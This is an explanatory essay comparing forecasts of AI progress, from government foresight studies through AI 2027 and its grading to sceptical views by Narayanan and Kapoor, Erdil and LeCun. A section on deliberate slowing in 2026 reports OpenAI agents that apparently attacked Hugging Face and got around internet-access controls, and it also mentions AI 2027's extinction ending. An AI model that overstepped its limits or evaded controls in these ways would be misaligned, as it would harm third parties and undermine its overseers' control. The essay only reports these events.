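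Detail makes a scenario more useful but less likely to come true. If a scenario contains ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Eli Lifland, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, described this trade-off in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026). He said vague statements are more likely to be true, but working through events in detail produces specific hypotheses that can be valuable even if they are improbable.

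Readers often find a story more believable when it has more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second outcome includes the first, so it can't be more likely, but the forecasters rated it about three times as probable.

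### Official foresight studies

The National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies, has published a *Global Trends* study every four years since 1997. For *Global Trends 2040*, published in March 2021, its staff reviewed earlier editions, commissioned research and consulted academics, Asian business leaders, African civil society groups and high school students in Washington. They thought they could project population, the environment, economics and technology with reasonable confidence, but not how people and governments would respond. They built five scenarios from the main uncertainties, gave them names such as "A World Adrift" and "Separate Silos", and warned that they were not predictions.

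The National Intelligence Council's study covers AI in its more predictable part. It expects AI to transform almost all industries and benefit almost every aspect of life by 2040. One chart separates narrow AI, which performs one specific task such as spam filtering or facial recognition, from AGI, whose "emergence and capability are unclear".

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) looks ahead to 2055 and assumes that predicting the future is impossible. Its Futures Team produced more than 60 research papers, consulted 47 academic institutions and involved over 10,000 people. The team identified 22 trends, one of which is that societies and economies will depend increasingly on AI. It also wrote five pathways to different world orders, which are based on how concentrated power is and how far states and other actors cooperate, and none of them depends on how capable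 AI becomes.

Each pathway has "watchpoints", events that would suggest the world is moving towards it. A global agreement on regulating technology would point to renewed cooperation between states, whereas a network of companies taking the lead on regulation would point to weaker states. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, according to Axios and the Associated Press. Neither event fits a watchpoint neatly, but the talks could be an early step towards renewed cooperation, and the accord could be one towards weaker states.

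The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, released in April 2025, drew more on technical experts. The researchers surveyed the organisation's network of scientists, held two workshops, and analysed national strategies and think-tank reports, partly with AI tools. They identified six broad trends, including a "race for AI and quantum superiority". The experts placed each trend on a timeline to full maturity and scored its impact on NATO from 0 to 10. Such a forecast would be hard to check because a trend like this race has no observable date of maturity.

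On general AI, NATO's researchers wrote only that if somebody develops it, its effects on research will be "even more revolutionary" than those of generative AI. They gave no probability that somebody will. The study also has a classified second volume, which the NATO Science and Technology Organization describes as recommendations on the technology NATO needs for future wars. That description doesn't suggest hidden knowledge about AI, and the organization accepts in the public volume that companies now drive even defence innovation.

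### Official statements that events have overtaken

The National Intelligence Council's chart went out of date fastest. Models such as Claude Fable 5.2 can write software, solve mathematics problems and answer legal questions, yet they still fail at work that people find manageable. The chart has no category for systems that do more than a single task but are not clearly AGI. The Council also expected people to work alongside machines in many future jobs, which programmers were already doing by 2026. American intelligence officials have since changed their emphasis, and their annual threat assessment of March 2026 calls AI a "defining technology", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

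An earlier UK government analysis stated that models would need better accuracy, reasoning, planning, memory and self-correction before autonomous agents could do more than basic tasks without human oversight. Developers have since improved these enough that models complete some software tasks that take a skilled person hours. The analysis was right about what was missing, but it gave no date, so we can't tell whether this progress was expected by 2026 or by 2040.

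NATO's researchers thought that the most advanced capabilities would probably be available for public use, so criminals and terrorists, as well as states, would have them. That now looks only half right, because a year later Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting their best cyber models to approved users. The restrictions may only delay what NATO expected, since open-weight models have recently matched the leading closed ones in cybersecurity after six to seven months.

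Most of the other statements are too broad for events to contradict. AI could be said to "transform" almost all industries by 2040 whether it replaces a tenth of their workers or nearly all of them. *A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* makes a different criticism, that NATO's researchers treated innovation as an outside force acting on politics, when political and cultural institutions also shape which technologies people develop and use. The same criticism applies to many technology forecasts.

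British officials have also written scenarios about AI, though only for 2030. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* reports that they range from a "slow burn" to a take-off and that departments are meant to use them as a shared baseline for planning. These are more useful for AI policy than five scenarios about the world order, because a plan that works in a slow burn may fail in a take-off.

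### AI 2027 and its grading

The best-known AI scenario is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland, the blogger Scott Alexander and two colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. In early 2027 OpenBrain's AI takes over all of the company's coding, and by the end of the year it is superintelligent. For much of this time OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own use, so the public sees little of what is happening. In one ending the company keeps racing China and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, people slow development and keep control.

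The scenario's main argument is that R&D feedback becomes self-sustaining once AI can do research well. A company could run many thousands of copies of such an AI, and progress would not have to wait for hospitals or law firms to adopt the technology.

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and is not a neutral judge, says that most of the earlier scenario came true. Its errors included the date of US restrictions on chip exports to China, which came almost two years earlier than Kokotajlo had written, and a wave of AI propaganda that did not arrive. Alexander subtitled his introduction "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" because 2027 was not every author's central estimate.

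*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's first months with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure weights categories such as benchmarks, revenue and compute equally. A simple average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those were about compute, which Lifland and Kokotajlo thought deserved less weight.

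| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome in the February grading |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Highest valuation of an AI company | $500 billion by June 2025 | $500 billion by October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Time horizon at 80% success | The authors' central model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

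The coding score may understate progress, because OpenAI audited the benchmark in 2026 and found that the tests for roughly one problem in six rejected correct solutions. The original time-horizon graph, by contrast, contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as it showed. The corrected model predicts an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's figure in May was about three hours. Reaching 120 hours by December would require a doubling every six weeks, so this prediction will probably fail.

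Other measures have moved towards the scenario since February. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would have $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026. Axios reported in September, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. The scenario's prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research was one of its weakest in the grading, mainly because it started from too high an estimate for early 2025. The AI Futures Project explained that this estimate was made before METR published a trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower. The scenario predicted that AI would make this research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR later estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving twice as fast, with 80% of the speedup due to R&D feedback, which implies a factor of about 1.8. The two quantities differ somewhat and METR's range is wide, but the prediction no longer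 looks far too high.

If progress had continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would have lasted from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted this to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected compute and research staff to grow more slowly. But by autumn, Lifland and colleagues had moved their forecast for AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers back to 2027. A pace measured over less than a year was evidently a weak basis for forecasting even two or three years ahead.

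The closeness of the race also makes it less plausible that a company could keep its best models to itself, as OpenBrain does in the story because its rivals are months behind. As Shlegeris argued, withholding a leading model is risky when rivals are close behind. A reader commenting on the grading had expected a company to hold such a model for at least four months, but thought customers were getting the best coding agents after about one month.

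Some sceptics have made predictions too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing especially frightening will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". METR's findings at Anthropic already count against the second prediction, though much depends on what "meaningfully" means.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, presented the main alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They separate three things that people often treat as one: better AI methods, useful products built on them, and adoption of those products. Methods can improve quickly while adoption stays slow, because organisations, laws and habits have to change.

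Narayanan and Kapoor's historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little by replacing a central steam engine with a central electric motor. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, but learning to do this took almost 40 years. In medicine, they point to a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found.

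The usual reply is that AI, unlike a motor, can do some of the adapting itself. A company doesn't rebuild its offices when it hires a remote worker, and AI that can do everything such a worker does might fit in as easily. AI is also unusually easy to adopt in AI research, since developers can use a model internally on the day it works. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even research needs feedback from the outside world. A model cannot learn by reasoning alone whether a drug is safe or a business plan will succeed, and experiments on people take time no matter how clever the experimenter is.

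*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written jointly by members of both camps, argues that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, and that such a system, if built soon, would not behave like one. It also argues that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. So Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for the AI that exists now and weaker as a forecast for 2050, because it assumes that better methods won't produce AI that needs much less help from its users.

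### Timelines of several decades

Good benchmark results need not lead every forecaster to expect human-level AI sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone can expect rapid benchmark gains and still think human-level AI is far away, if they consider benchmarks weak evidence about it. This is a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company the researcher Ege Erdil co-founded.

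In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil gave a median date of around 2045 for AI that can do all remote work, meaning any job a person can do through a computer. He also co-authored GATE, the economic model whose median settings give AGI in 2034, so he evidently does not share that forecast.

His argument starts from the many abilities AI still lacks. Language models became good at mathematics and programming before they could reliably manage a long project, learn a job over months or understand a video as well as a child does. Each new set of abilities has so far come with a very large increase in compute. Between AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the current boom in 2012, and Grok 3 in 2025, the compute used in the largest training runs grew almost a billionfold. If today's largest run uses about 4.5 × 10^27 operations and growth continues at fourfold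 a year until the end of 2029, the largest run will then be only about 70 times bigger than today's. After that, limits on money and power would slow growth. If the missing abilities need several more thousandfold increases in compute, they will take decades.

Erdil also doubts that AI research can speed up greatly without more chips for experiments.

Events since Erdil wrote count somewhat against his view. Managing longer tasks was one of the abilities he said AI lacked, and the time horizon has grown from under two hours in spring 2025 to at least 16 hours. Anthropic's AI has also apparently sped up the company's research while chips are still scarce. But METR's findings on work that needs judgement, and Naam's figures on real research tasks, are closer to what Erdil would expect.

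### The need for new methods

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, however large they become. According to Alliancy, he still called them "not a viable path" to it in September 2026. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed an alternative that learns how the world behaves, mainly by watching it, and plans by predicting the consequences of its actions.

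In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun compared the amount of data that children and language models learn from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the eyes have sent the brain about 10^15 bytes, at roughly 20 megabytes a second. The text used to train a large language model came to about 2 × 10^13 bytes, a fiftieth as much, though a person would need well over 100,000 years to read it. LeCun concluded that text alone cannot contain most of what people know about the physical world.

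Critics reply that most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and that people born blind become as intelligent as anyone else. LeCun has also underestimated what models can learn from text. In 2022 he told Fridman that even a hypothetical "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. Within about a year, OpenAI's models could answer such questions, although answering them is much easier than controlling a robot that clears the table.

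His other well-known argument is that errors accumulate. If a model has a chance *e* of making an uncorrected mistake at each step, its chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at 1%, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps almost never. The formula is correct, but *e* is not fixed. Models now check their work, and METR's 50% time horizon has grown about 240-fold since GPT-4. Under this formula, that means uncorrected errors per minute of work have become about 240 times rarer. Long tasks are hard for language models, but the argument doesn't set a limit on how long a task they can complete.

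Human-level AI might not take several decades even if it requires a new method. LeCun wrote in 2024 that it would take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and five years later OpenAI had built ChatGPT on it. A new design might spread at least as quickly, since companies already have the chips and could use AI to help develop it.

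### Deliberate slowing in 2026

Forecasters often assume that nobody will deliberately slow AI down, but OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026. In July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out a cyber attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra*, kept its largest planned run of one type of training on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got around controls on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would then pause all other training of its most capable models, as well as tests and use involving tools. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks.

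These pauses barely affected what customers could buy. Anthropic set a new ECI record with Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. The postponed pretraining may have more effect in 2027, but a single six-week delay moves a 2040 forecast by only six weeks. If companies lost six weeks every year, 20 years of progress would take about 22 years and seven months. Doubling or halving the rate of progress would have a much larger effect.

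A law or treaty that limited compute for years could delay AI by much more, but political signals in 2026 were mixed. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed it was needed. But President Trump vowed the same month never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

Dangerous new abilities and accidents prompted the pauses, which suggests that slowing is more likely when progress is fast. Forecasters should therefore not add the same delay to every scenario. Companies and governments would have many more reasons to intervene in a world like that of AI 2027 than in one where adoption is slow.

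### The positions compared

| Assumption | AI 2027 | Narayanan and Kapoor | Erdil | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of R&D feedback | Strong enough to go from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year | Limited by the need to test ideas in the world | Weak without more chips for experiments | Little help if it only improves language models |
| Limits on inputs | Feedback overtakes them | Less important than slow adoption | Decisive after about 2030 | Less important than the design of the AI |
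| Need for new methods | AI finds any that are missing | Some, but methods are not the main delay | Several missing abilities, which may come with more compute | Essential |
| Speed of adoption | Unimportant at first, then very fast | Decades | Gradual, as AI learns more kinds of work | Secondary |
| Physical bottlenecks | Superintelligent AI overcomes them within years | Part of why adoption is slow | Serious, especially for robots | AI must first learn how the physical world works |
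| Deliberate slowing | Decides which ending happens | Ordinary regulation slows risky uses | Not needed to explain the delay | Not needed to explain the delay |

A hidden lead of a few months matters under only one of these positions. In AI 2027, most of the critical year's events happen inside a company, so outsiders four months behind would miss a third of that year. If adoption takes decades or a new method is necessary, nobody gains much from having the next language model a little early.

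### How much paid work AI could do in 2040

The assumptions lead to very different answers to concrete questions, such as what share of paid work AI could do in 2040 as well as people and no more expensively. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020) that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs accounted for 46% of wages. That 46% is a rough measure of the work AI could do through a computer. The jobs that account for the other 54% of wages mostly require somebody to be present.

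Someone who accepts AI 2027's view of feedback would expect AI to do all computer work by about 2030. That leaves ten years in which very capable AI can design robots and the factories to build them. Suppose that by 2040 robots can do 90% of the remaining work, and the rest is either held back by material shortages or still too awkward for machines.

Someone who agrees with Erdil doesn't expect AI to be able to do all remote work until around 2045. By 2040, AI might be able to do 70% of remote work. Superintelligent AI would not have helped to develop robots by then, so suppose robots can do 10% of the work that can't be done remotely. These percentages illustrate the two positions, and neither side has published them as estimates.

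| Type of job | Share of wages | AI could do in 2040, fast feedback | AI could do in 2040, Erdil's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible from home | 46% | 100% | 70% |
| Other | 54% | 90% | 10% |
| All paid work | 100% | 95% | 38% |

Of the 57-point difference, 43 points come from physical work and 14 from computer work. For this question, whether AI that matches programmers and researchers could then solve robotics within a decade matters more than when that AI arrives. The public argument is mostly about when it will arrive.

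Narayanan and Kapoor would object that AI's abilities are the wrong thing to ask about. If AI could do 95% of paid work in 2040 and employers had handed over a quarter of that, it would be doing about 24% of paid work. If it could do 38% and employers had handed over three fifths of that, it would be doing about 23%, so labour statistics alone could not show which view of its abilities was right. The National Intelligence Council gave a lower estimate, but of a different quantity. It expected automation to eliminate 9% of jobs by 2040 and transform another third, according to Global Village Space's *US predictions for 2040 are alarming*.
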